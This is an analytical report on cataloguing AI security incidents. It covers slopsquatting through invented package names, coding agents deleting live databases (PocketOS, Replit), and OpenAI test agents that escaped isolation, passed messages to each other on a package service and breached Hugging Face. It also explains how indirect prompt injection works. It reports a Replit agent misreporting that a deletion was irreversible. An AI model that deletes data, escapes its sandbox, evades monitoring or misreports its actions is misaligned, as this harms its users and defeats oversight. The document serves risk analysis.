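*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a publicly downloadable dataset that draws on CVE, GitHub's advisories, the AI Incident Database and dozens of other sources. Its release notice gives the total as 7,725 records, 11 more than OWASP's 7,714. No published account connects the two figures, so the dataset should serve only as a comparison.

The dataset defines incidents broadly, counting real attacks, published vulnerabilities, attacks that researchers have demonstrated and findings from security tests. One source is garak, NVIDIA's program for testing LLMs for weaknesses, and the dataset has an entry for each of garak's probes. Because a probe is a test, it can have an entry even if nothing has gone wrong. The dataset leaves out harms from bias or unfairness unless they also involve a security failure. Air Canada's chatbot, which nobody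 attacked or misused, seems to fall outside its definition too. A dataset that applied these rules strictly would contain few misinformation incidents.

The dataset merges two records if they match on any of four tests, tried in order: they share a CVE identifier, they share an identifier from the original source, they cite the same web address, or they have similar titles and dates within a year of each other. The merged record keeps all the labels of both and the higher of the two severities. The maintainer keeps a list of retired identifiers so that someone who cites an old one can still find the surviving record.

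These rules are sensible, but each can fail. A security company may describe two unrelated attacks in one article, and a shared web address would then merge them. Merges can also chain together. If a vendor's notice lists flaws A and B, it will merge with a record about A and another about B, combining all three, although CVE lists A and B separately because they need separate fixes. Duplicates can also survive, for instance when one database lists a case under a technical title and another under a newspaper headline. Anyone who applied such rules to a hazard log would need a person to check the results, at least the title matches.

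### A check from GitHub's advisories

Vulnerability databases can be checked on their own. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied security advisories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code. Each advisory describes a flaw in a software package and lists the affected versions, a severity rating and usually one or more CWE weakness types.

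They searched the advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" (a popular toolkit for building LLM applications) and found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. Keywords can match software that has little to do with LLMs, so they reviewed every package by hand. LLM functions were the main purpose of 84 packages, which had 226 advisories. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools that often support LLM systems, such as databases for embeddings. They excluded the remaining 33 packages and drew a random sample of 100 from the other 260 advisories.

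Two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory to one or more of OWASP's 2025 categories. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (which corrects for chance agreement; 1 is perfect), and they settled differences by discussion. The results are below, with the CWE weaknesses that most often accompanied each category.

| OWASP 2025 category | Advisories out of 100 | Most frequent CWE weaknesses |
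| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply chain | 44 | Operating-system command injection (9), missing authentication (6) |
| Excessive agency | 20 | Command injection (8), operating-system command injection (5) |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Command injection (5), cross-site scripting (4) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | None in more than three |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Allocating resources without limits (5) |
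| Improper output handling | 12 | Command injection (4), operating-system command injection (3) |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Unsafe deserialization (4) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | None in more than three |
| System prompt leakage | 0 | None |
| Misinformation | 0 | None |

In command injection, an attacker gets a system to execute text they chose as a command. In cross-site scripting, the attacker's code runs in another person's browser. In unsafe deserialization, a program rebuilds data from an untrusted source in a way that can run code hidden inside it. All of these flaws are much older than LLMs. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding weakness in the sample. In the full set of 295, the most common weakness was code injection, which is also old, with 24 occurrences.

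The large supply chain count needs careful interpretation because the advisories concern packages that other people build into their products, so almost any flaw in them is a supply chain risk for somebody. Supply chain also appeared with 37 different CWE weaknesses, far more than a single kind of defect would produce.

Both classifications are useful because they describe different parts of one accident sequence. In one advisory, an attacker's prompt influenced what a model passed to a tool, and the system sent the unchecked output to an interface that executed it. The CWE label records the defect in the code, while the OWASP labels record how the attacker reached it, through prompt injection, then improper output handling, then excessive agency. That combination appeared seven times. It is a real version of the refund agent example, in which three entries described one payment made on an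 invented policy.

Thirty-seven of the 100 advisories carried more than one label, and the numbers in the table add up to 136. Adding up the categories to count flaws would overstate the total by 36%. OWASP's corpus has the same problem if its classifiers could assign several labels, though using the labels only to rank categories causes less error, since every category is counted the same way. Allowing one label per record would avoid the inflated total but distort the counts in another way, because the classifier would have to choose between a cause and its effect.

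That choice could account for part of the low rank of prompt injection. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories in the GitHub sample, ten also carried the label for excessive agency, so at most eight could have been about prompt injection alone. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record one label and tended to choose the harm over the method of attack, many prompt injections would have been left out of the count even though no defence had stopped them. The sample also shows that the weakness is common in published software, which fits OWASP's decision to keep it high on the list. It fits less well with prompt injection's rank outside the top ten in the vulnerability record, and the difference must come from the labels, the choice of databases or the records of harm.

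The study covers only one year and one source, its keyword search may have missed advisories that never mention LLMs by name, and assigning categories involves judgement. It also uses the 2025 categories, whereas OWASP sorted its records for the 2026 edition.

### Why misinformation ranked so high

None of the 100 sampled advisories was about misinformation. If seven of the 260 eligible advisories had been, a random sample of that size would have missed all seven only about 3% of the time, so misinformation is almost certainly rare in this kind of data. Shifat and colleagues suggest that the zero may reflect what gets reported, not an absence of risk, which seems right. An advisory tells users which version of a package to avoid. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, there is usually no version to avoid, and nobody would think of filing an advisory.

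If other vulnerability databases resemble GitHub's, nearly all the misinformation records in OWASP's corpus came from the harm database, and misinformation's rank depends heavily on how many records each source supplied. As an invented example, suppose 60% of the usable harm records concern misinformation, the rest fall outside the ten categories, and the vulnerability records follow the proportions in the GitHub sample.

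If 1,500 of the 6,639 records were harm records, misinformation would have 900 and rank fourth, behind supply chain (about 2,260, or 44% of the other 5,139), excessive agency and prompt injection. If 3,000 were harm records, misinformation would rank first with 1,800, ahead of supply chain with about 1,600. The only difference between the two cases is the number of harm records. OWASP's published figures do not include the number of records from each source.

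The 1,075 discarded records could also have skewed the mix. Shifat and colleagues found that advisories have no field showing whether an LLM was involved, so they had to work it out by reading about each package. A short vulnerability database entry may therefore lack the detail a classifier needs, whereas a news story about a chatbot usually explains what the chatbot did. If OWASP discarded more vulnerability records than harm records, it unintentionally raised the share of misinformation.

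The two meanings of "misinformation" could also have caused classification errors. A harm database can contain deepfakes and propaganda, and a classifier that did not separate them from a model's own errors would put a fake video of a politician in the same category as a hospital chatbot's invented doses. The published accounts do not describe how the classifiers handled this or how often they were wrong. MIT's tracker relies on LLMs to sort the AI Incident Database's reports, and *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight LLMs with expert reviewers to test whether the models were as consistent as people.

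Duplicates could also affect the count, though probably less. The press reports newsworthy failures many times, so counting reports would inflate the total for misinformation if its cases attract journalists. A vulnerability can also appear several times, in GitHub's database, under a CVE identifier and in a vendor's notice. Without knowing which duplicates OWASP removed, we can't tell which way the count is biased.

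Practitioners may still be underrating misinformation. Harm records describe things that happened to people, and security staff who work on vulnerabilities would rarely see them, which is a good reason for a security list to consult a harm database. The records support that much, but not the stronger claim that misinformation is more frequent than, say, command injection through an agent, because that claim compares events in one database with defects in another.

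For the same reason, a team should not turn an OWASP rank into a likelihood. A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of deployed assistants or questions answered, and the corpus has none. If the dose assistant answers 200,000 questions a year, the team can estimate how often it gives a wrong dose by checking a sample of its answers, and 6,639 records of other people's failures will not improve that estimate much. The records are more useful for finding hazards the team has overlooked. The hospital's safety team might read a few harm reports about medical chatbots and discover that its log has no entry for an assistant that gives a correct dose for the wrong patient.

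## Invented package names: one cause, with and without an attacker

Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. A package is ready-made code that a developer can add to a program with one command. Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. Anyone can upload to either. When a model invents a name, the result depends on whether somebody has registered it, and on who did. The developer may lose only five minutes, or an attacker may get into the company's systems.

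### What happens after the mistake

*Slopsquatting*, a technical brief from the security company Trend Micro, describes a mild case. An agent wrote code that crashed, then recommended installing a package named starlette-reverse-proxy to fix it. The installation failed because PyPI had no such package. Trend Micro points out that if an attacker had published malicious code under that name, installing it could have compromised the whole system.

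A name can also belong to an unrelated package. In the blog post *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for a Python tool to extract tables from PDF files. The right package is tabula-py, but a model may recommend tabula, which only formats text tables and was last released in 2012. The installation succeeds, and the developer finds the error only when the code does not work. Schipper also looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of invented packages, and found something on PyPI under all four. This may be common with weaker models. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names invented by small models running on a developer's own computer were already on PyPI, as low-quality squats (packages that mainly occupy a name) or lookalikes.

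*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting. The attacker asks models many programming questions, notes which packages in the answers do not exist, and registers malicious packages under those names. Later, a developer asks a similar question, receives one of the names and installs the package, which runs the attacker's code. The attacker never contacts the developer or tampers with the model. Registration is free, neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, and Churilov estimates that searching five models for invented names costs about $1,160 in model fees.

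Checking that a package exists before installing it, which is the usual advice, catches only names that nobody has registered, and those installations would have failed anyway. If the name is registered, the check passes even when the package is the wrong one or malicious.

### How often models invent names

The main measurement comes from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, along with tasks another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. This produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. To find out which packages a sample needed, they read any install commands in it and also asked the model. They compared the names with full lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

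The models recommended 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of the commercial models, at 3.59%.

In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, nearly 40,000 questions each. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek's model, the only one of the five with public weights, did about as well as the others. The best models seem to have improved little since 2024, but the comparison is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements and did not ask the models what their code needed. The questions had also been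 public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates. They counted some correct import statements as inventions because a Python package can have a different name from the module that a program imports. Correcting this and several smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

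Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, at least two of which have under two billion parameters. Retrieval-augmented generation lowered the average to 11.5%. A team that wants a rate for its log should measure the model it uses, because the published rates differ by a factor of about seven.

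Once an attacker registers an invented name, a lookup counts it as real, so the model's apparent error rate falls as the danger rises. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) corrects for this by also counting as invented any package first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Churilov compares the registration date with the time when the model produced the name. Neither method catches a suggestion like tabula, which was registered long ago. Estimating how often a model recommends the wrong real package requires a person to check a sample of its answers.

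### Why the same name has to come back

An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if models produce it again after the attacker has registered it. Without an attacker, repetition makes no difference, because a hundred different invented names cause as many failed installations as one name repeated a hundred times.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented package and asked each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. They also found that restricting a model to its more probable next words did not reduce the inventions. A recurring name is often the model's preferred answer, so asking again often won't help. This part of the study covered only Python and four models, all now old.

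An attacker does not know exactly what a victim will ask or which model the victim uses, so it matters more whether a name turns up across questions and models. In the 2024 data, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model, which limits what an attacker can achieve by registering one name. But Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the data but account for 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Churilov asked each model each question only once, so most of the repeats within a model must have come from different questions.

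*WildCode Revisited* (2025) is more reassuring, concluding that newer models invent fewer packages and mostly make one-off mistakes. But it found only 47 invented Python modules among 403, a sample too small to show much about rare names that recur. The two findings are compatible if most invented names are rare and a few are very common. Invented names for agent skills, files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job, follow a similar pattern. In one experiment in *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), an attacker who registered the 500 most frequent invented skill names would cover 57% of the invented recommendations.

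People can also make an invented name recur by copying it. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) describes react-codeshift, an npm package name that a model made up in October 2025. By January, 237 GitHub repositories referred to it, and some included instructions for agents to install it. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traced the spread to skill files that people had copied and translated without checking; a better model would not remove those copies.

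### Cases outside the laboratory

None of the best-known cases shows every step from a model inventing a package name to a compromised computer. In the clearest demonstration, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered a harmless, empty package under the name huggingface-cli, which models kept recommending in place of the real huggingface_hub. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, a Czech trade article, reports that the package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months and that Alibaba copied the invented command into the documentation of one of its own projects. Some of the downloads may have come from automated tools, but Alibaba's documentation shows that professionals do pass such names on.

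The largest recent campaign is weaker evidence of slopsquatting than its publicity suggests. In August 2026, somebody published more than 700 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. Despite its title, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* says only that the names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes many of them as combinations of recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl". That looks more like the output of a name generator than a set of names invented by language models, and neither company shows a model recommending any of the packages.

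Churilov's data come closer, because they start from names that models did invent. When Churilov checked the registries in November 2026, about six months after the models produced the names, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282. At least one of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test. Neither figure proves that an attacker chose a name because a model suggested it. Aikido, which sells protection against such packages, writes "We think so" about whether slopsquatting is happening, but concedes that it cannot prove attackers' intentions.

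That gap matters for attribution but less for a risk log. A developer who installs a malicious package on a model's advice has the same problem whether the attacker studied models, expected a typing error or picked the name at random.

### Where the catalogues put it

OWASP's 2025 misinformation entry covers the attack as well as the accident, since its first attack scenario is slopsquatting. A malicious package is also a compromised third-party component, so a security analyst could just as reasonably file the attack under supply chain.

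MITRE's ATLAS has a technique named "Discover LLM Hallucination". *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) matched ATLAS techniques with an older version of the OWASP list and left the OWASP column blank for this one. The blank is defensible, because the technique is an attacker's search for invented names, while the nearest OWASP entry at the time, overreliance, was about the model's users. But a team that reads the blank as "no counterpart" will open a new record for a hazard it has already logged.

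NIST's profile for generative AI uses the word "confabulation" for false content that a model states confidently. The term fits an invented package name whether or not an attacker is involved. Sonatype filed the August packages under CWE-506, the weakness type for embedded malicious code, which describes what is inside the package, not how the developer came to install it. A single bad installation could therefore produce two records, one under each heading.

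### One cause and two rows

Suppose the developers who maintain the dose assistant use a coding model, accept 4,000 answers from it a year and run its install commands as given. The defect is that nothing checks suggested packages against a list the team has approved. If 3% of the answers contain an invented name, which is within Churilov's range, the team can expect about 120 such answers a year. This estimate suits the accidental case, with no attacker, because it is based on many similar events and should hold until the team changes its model or its way of working.

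The attack has to be estimated differently. If only one of the 2,282 names leads to malware, the 120 suggestions would produce about 0.05 compromises a year. Churilov did not inspect 22 other registered packages, and if all of those were malicious too, the figure would be 1.2. Both figures assume that every invented name is equally likely to come up, which understates the risk because an attacker would choose the common ones.

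If an attacker registered the names that all five models invent, except four that outsiders cannot register, there would be about 48 compromises a year, because those names account for about 40% of invented mentions. PyPI's rules would block many of these names. Its security team found that only 41 of the PyPI names on Churilov's earlier, longer list, about a third, were open to registration. If the same share applied here, the estimate would be 16 a year. In the August campaign, one person or group published hundreds of packages in two days, so the estimate could rise from 0.05 to 16 within a week with no change in the model's error rate.

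There is some evidence that attackers are not rushing to register these names. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months, and those names were registered no faster than the unpublished ones. But the archive containing the list had only 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it. A low figure for the likelihood of attack is fair for now, provided the log gives the date of the last registry check and treats the figure as a judgement about what attackers will choose to do.

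| Field | Accident | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared cause | Nothing checks suggested packages against an approved list | The same |
| Initiator | Model suggests an unregistered name or an unrelated package | Attacker has registered a name that the model invents |
| Harm | Lost time, and occasionally the wrong code in the assistant | Attacker's code on a developer's computer, and possibly in the assistant |
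| Likelihood | About 120 failed installations a year; wrong packages still to measure | 0.05 to 1.2 a year now; 16 or more after a targeted campaign |
| Basis | Error rate multiplied by answers accepted | Registry checks and judgement about attackers |
| Revise when | The team changes its model or its way of working | A new registration or campaign comes to light, and monthly in any case |
| Safeguard | Approved list | The same list, which counts once |

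A single row could not hold this information because it would have only one likelihood and one severity. Pairing the 120 with the severity of a break-in would predict a compromise every three days, and pairing the 0.05 with a few lost minutes would make the problem look too small to fix.

Recording two separate causes would also be wrong, because one repair removes both problems and CVE would give them a single identifier. If the causes were separate, the development team might add a check that packages exist and close its record, while the security team bought a malware scanner and closed its own. The build would still install any package the model named that passed both checks. If both teams later adopted the approved list, an assessor could credit it twice.

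The attacker's registration is a cause in its own right, since there would be no break-in without it, but it is an initiator that the hospital cannot repair. If the developers' computers hold passwords to live patient systems, that defect might deserve its own record. It makes an attack far worse but a failed installation no worse, so its record should link only to the attack.

The two rows also cover the same suggestions. When an attacker registers an invented name, an installation that would have failed succeeds, and the event moves from the first row to the second. Adding 120 and 16 would give 136 bad installations from 120 invented names, so the accident figure must fall by as much as the attack figure rises.

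## Agents that exceed their authority: accident, attack or both

A coding model that invents a package name does no harm until somebody runs the install command, but an agent runs commands itself and can do damage before anyone has read its output. OWASP covers this risk under excessive agency and names excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy as the root causes. Two events in 2026 fit this category to different degrees. In April, a coding agent deleted a small company's live database with no attacker involved. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

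### A deletion with no attacker

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent was working on a staging environment, a separate copy used for testing.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token (a string that works like a password) on the user's computer and used it to order the deletion. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The initiator was its error in treating the deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

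All three of OWASP's root causes were present. Permissions were excessive because the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, the widest access Railway offers. Railway also had tokens limited to one project or one environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Functionality was excessive because a program's command to delete a database took effect at once, whereas a deletion made through Railway's website waited 48 hours and could be undone. Autonomy was excessive because nobody had to approve the command.

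Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. These losses were serious for a small business but injured nobody, so a safety team that counts only injuries as harm would not log them.

The same command also appeared to delete the database's backups, which disappeared from the customer's view. Railway kept separate off-site copies for disasters and later recovered all the data. Only the off-site copies were independent of the database. An assessor who had counted the ordinary backups as a second barrier would have given double credit, because one command removed them along with the database.

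A similar event in July 2025 shows why instructions are a weak safeguard. An agent made by Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and after the agent had repeatedly been told to leave things alone. It still had access to the database because the instructions did not remove it. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its system for undoing changes and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. The first and last of these changes restrict what the agent is able to do.

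The Replit agent also wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be undone, which delayed the recovery. The false claim is misinformation and needs its own record, linked to the same accident.

### One permission and several initiators

PocketOS's token would have been just as dangerous if something else had triggered the deletion. A developer might type "remove the old volume" when two volumes are old. An attacker might hide an instruction in a file the agent reads, the method behind the EchoLeak attack covered in the next section. A thief might copy the token and use it without the agent. The safety team would log the first as a hazard and the security team would register the other two as threats, but all three depend on the same excess permission.

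Railway says it has extended the 48-hour delay to deletions ordered by programs and is reviewing how customers choose tokens. The table shows how each remedy would work against each initiator, assuming the developer had given the agent a token for the staging environment only.

| Initiator | Token limited to staging | 48-hour delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model error during work on staging | Live data out of reach | Data recoverable |
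| Ambiguous request about live data | No help if the task needs live access | Recoverable if somebody notices in time |
| Instruction hidden in a file | Damage confined to staging | Deleted data recoverable, copied data not |
| Thief with a copy of the token | Damage confined to staging | Same as above |

Both remedies help both teams, though unequally. The delay is most useful against mistakes, because the person who made the request is likely to notice them. It doesn't stop an intruder from reading the data. The narrower token protects against both mistakes and intruders, except where the work requires live access.

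Separate safety and security records can make a worthwhile fix look too expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that each deletion costs a company $100,000. The safety team expects 0.06 deletions a year from errors and ambiguous requests, and the security team expects 0.02 from attacks. Tokens with narrower permissions would prevent three quarters of each kind and cost $5,000 a year to manage. This would save the safety team $4,500 a year and the security team $1,500, so neither could justify the expense alone, but together they would save $6,000. If each record refers to the shared cause, whoever is responsible for that cause can add the two savings.

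### A test that became an intrusion

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems to learn which safeguards they need before release. In July 2026 it was running one such test, ExploitGym, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. According to an OpenAI technical report, the test ran in an isolated environment, and the company left out the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure what the models could do. The agents got around the isolation and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for the answers to the test.

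The difficulty of the test largely prompted the agents' behavior. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces reasoning in which an agent described its own action as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. Unlike in the PocketOS deletion, the agent had not confused a test system with a live one. There was also no attacker in the ordinary sense. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". From OpenAI's side, the initiator was a fault in its own models, but from Hugging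 Face's side it was an intruder.

Whether a team labels such an incident an accident, an attack or both, it should estimate the likelihood as it would for an attack. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that something had compromised an internal service that supplied software packages to the test environment. Its staff took the service offline, removed a login that the agents shared and blocked the weak points they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. Past failure rates are a poor guide here because agents, unlike ordinary faults, can look for a new route when somebody closes the old one. Johnson's warning about motivated adversaries therefore applies even though nobody meant any harm.

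OWASP's three causes explain part of the event. The agents needed the package service only to download software, but they could also store files on it, and they used it to leave messages for one another. They used the login OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw, so this is a clear case of excessive functionality. There was also excessive autonomy, because some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow, and the system that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble did not cover these tests.

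Permissions are harder to classify. The agents had no internet access of their own, but the package service had it for a limited purpose, and previously unknown flaws in the service let the agents use it. Nobody had granted them this access, so a register with a single entry for excessive agency would omit the flaws, which need their own records and repairs. The case also shows that a review must cover an agent's own settings, every service the agent can reach, and what those services can reach in turn.

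| Field | PocketOS deletion | Hugging Face intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiator | Agent's error during an unrelated task | Agents seeking answers to a test, many of them stuck on unsolved tasks |
| Functions | Immediate deletion with no undo | Storing files on a service meant for downloads |
| Permissions | Token for the whole account | No direct internet access, but a route through a connected service |
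| Autonomy | No approval before deletion | No approval of actions and no monitoring of reasoning |
| Harm | Outage, lost bookings, data later recovered | Unauthorised access to internal data and credentials at Hugging Face |
| Missing safeguard | Narrow token, delayed deletion | Stronger isolation, monitoring, and limits used in released products |

OpenAI has since tested some of the missing safeguards. In the same test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt (the standing instructions) and surrounding software used in OpenAI's released products. OpenAI also believes that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This second claim calls for some caution, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight for the investigation, and the present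 system may have the same advantage. The first result is encouraging, but it only covers how often the models misbehave. Lemkin's agent also had instructions, and it was able to do damage because it still had access.

### Who recorded the events, and under what heading

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous system, refers to "the attacker" and reports that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, also under the heading of security, and called the event an unprecedented cyber incident.

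By late August OpenAI had changed, or at least widened, its classification of the incident. Its technical report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. In the report, OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. Security professionals outside the company have kept to the original classification. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes the event as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

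Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records concern the same event, but they are not duplicates, because neither company's repairs would make the other's unnecessary. Hugging Face had to fix faults in how its systems processed datasets, while OpenAI had to repair its isolation, monitoring and model training. The harm to Hugging Face happened only once, however, so an industry-wide tally that took one incident from each company would count it twice.

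The two companies matched their records by shared details rather than by title. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating an alert of its own, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had left on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Two teams merging their logs can use the same kind of evidence, because a shared account name or server is a much better reason to link records than a similar description.

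People at OpenAI failed to connect records of the same problem. An internal team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same behaviour, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the failure of the package service led to a third investigation. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the messages were. They treated the incident as a compromised service and repaired that service, which left the agents' behaviour unchanged.

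A single hazard entry, such as "agents can communicate outside their tests", might have alerted the people who handled the July failure to the May observation. No one can know whether they would then have stopped the tests. OpenAI has since begun adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its safety incident plan, which will name the teams that must respond and the people who can halt a run.

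### Taxonomies that combine accidents and attacks

Published taxonomies disagree on whether to group an agent's accidents with attacks. The AI Incident Database labels the Replit deletion using an MIT scheme that has separate domains for malicious actors, privacy and security, and AI system failures. A program put the case under AI system failures, as a lack of capability or robustness, and marked it unintentional. If a hidden instruction had caused the same deletion, the case would probably have gone under malicious actors or privacy and security, so someone searching only one domain for deletions would miss the other case.

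The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news and labels them automatically. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the incident under two headings, "safety" and "robustness and digital security". This suits an event that two teams might record, provided nobody adds the totals for the two headings and counts the event twice.

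The monitor's descriptions need checking before anyone copies them into a log. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse", although nobody intended to misuse the agent. It also describes the data loss as permanent, whereas Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The PocketOS entry lists significant data loss, which Railway later reversed. A severity rating based on either entry would probably be too high.

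Google's Secure AI Framework has a risk called rogue actions, which means unintended actions by an agent, whether accidental or malicious. In 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures that separates security from safety by the kind of damage, with little regard to intent. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a safety failure harms users or society. The PocketOS deletion made data unavailable, so it would be a security failure even though there was no attacker. It also harmed PocketOS's customers, so a second analyst could reasonably classify it as a safety failure.

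Google's heading is more convenient for finding shared causes because one excess permission leads to one entry. That entry still needs separate rows for accident and attack, as in the package example. Microsoft's scheme makes the damage clearer but can produce two entries for one deletion.

The AI Incident Database groups a new case under an old one, as a "variant", if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. This prevents near-identical entries, but each variant is a separate event. If the same agent deleted ten more databases in the same way, the number of incidents might stay at one. A team should therefore include variants when it wants to know how often a problem happens, and leave them out when it wants a list of different problems.

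### Whether limits on agents also prevent repairs

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, did not welcome the higher rank that OWASP gave excessive agency in 2026. He told ReversingLabs that a system can repair itself only if the AI has enough agency to do so. Restricting an agent for safety would therefore make it worse at finding and closing its own security gaps. He also doubts that approval steps can work, because an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time, so nobody can approve it in advance. He prefers systems that detect failures quickly, find the exact cause and adapt.

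Dave Hayes, a vice president at FusionAuth, which sells software for managing logins, argued in the same article that no one can guarantee a model will not be fooled, but software outside the model can enforce exactly what it is permitted to do afterwards. An agent's credential should reach only what the task needs, expire soon and be easy to revoke. On this view, limiting permissions does not reduce the agent's skill, since an agent with read-only access can still search the code for a fault and propose a repair for a person to apply. Railway's own agent works in a similar way, preparing changes to a customer's code and holding destructive operations until the user has reviewed them.

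The PocketOS case supports Hayes. The agent deleted the database while attempting a repair, and its extra authority made the attempt disastrous. With a token for only the staging environment, it could have attempted the same fix and failed harmlessly.

But Maccherone has a point that Hayes does not fully answer. If a live service fails at three in the morning, an agent that can only propose a repair has to wait for somebody to wake up. Giving it the right permission in advance requires knowing which repair it will need. Railway's delayed deletion partly solves this, because the agent can still act and a person can reverse the result. It also provides some of the quick feedback that Maccherone wants. The method fails for actions that cannot be undone, such as copying private data out of a company, so permissions matter most there.

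The Hugging Face event is a harder case for Hayes's advice. OpenAI had followed something like it, leaving the models' skill intact for the test and relying on the surrounding system to contain them. The models then used that skill to find flaws in the software that enforced the limits. Permissions are exact only if the programs that check them work correctly, and an agent good at finding security flaws is the most likely to find flaws in those programs.

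OpenAI's response draws on both positions. It has tightened isolation and put independent layers of control around risky work, which it acknowledges slows its research. It is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in those controls. This is close to Maccherone's recommendation of more agency "pointed at the right thing", but it creates another agent with considerable skill and access, which needs an entry in both the hazard log and the security register.

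## Indirect prompt injection and its many catalogue names

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This lets an outsider misuse an assistant's access without stealing its login or changing its settings. Most catalogues of AI security risks include this attack, but under different names, and some split it across several entries. A company that copies from more than one catalogue can therefore log the same attack many times. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, fits at least ten catalogue headings.

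### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails, documents and chats that the employee can open. EchoLeak exploited that search in four steps:

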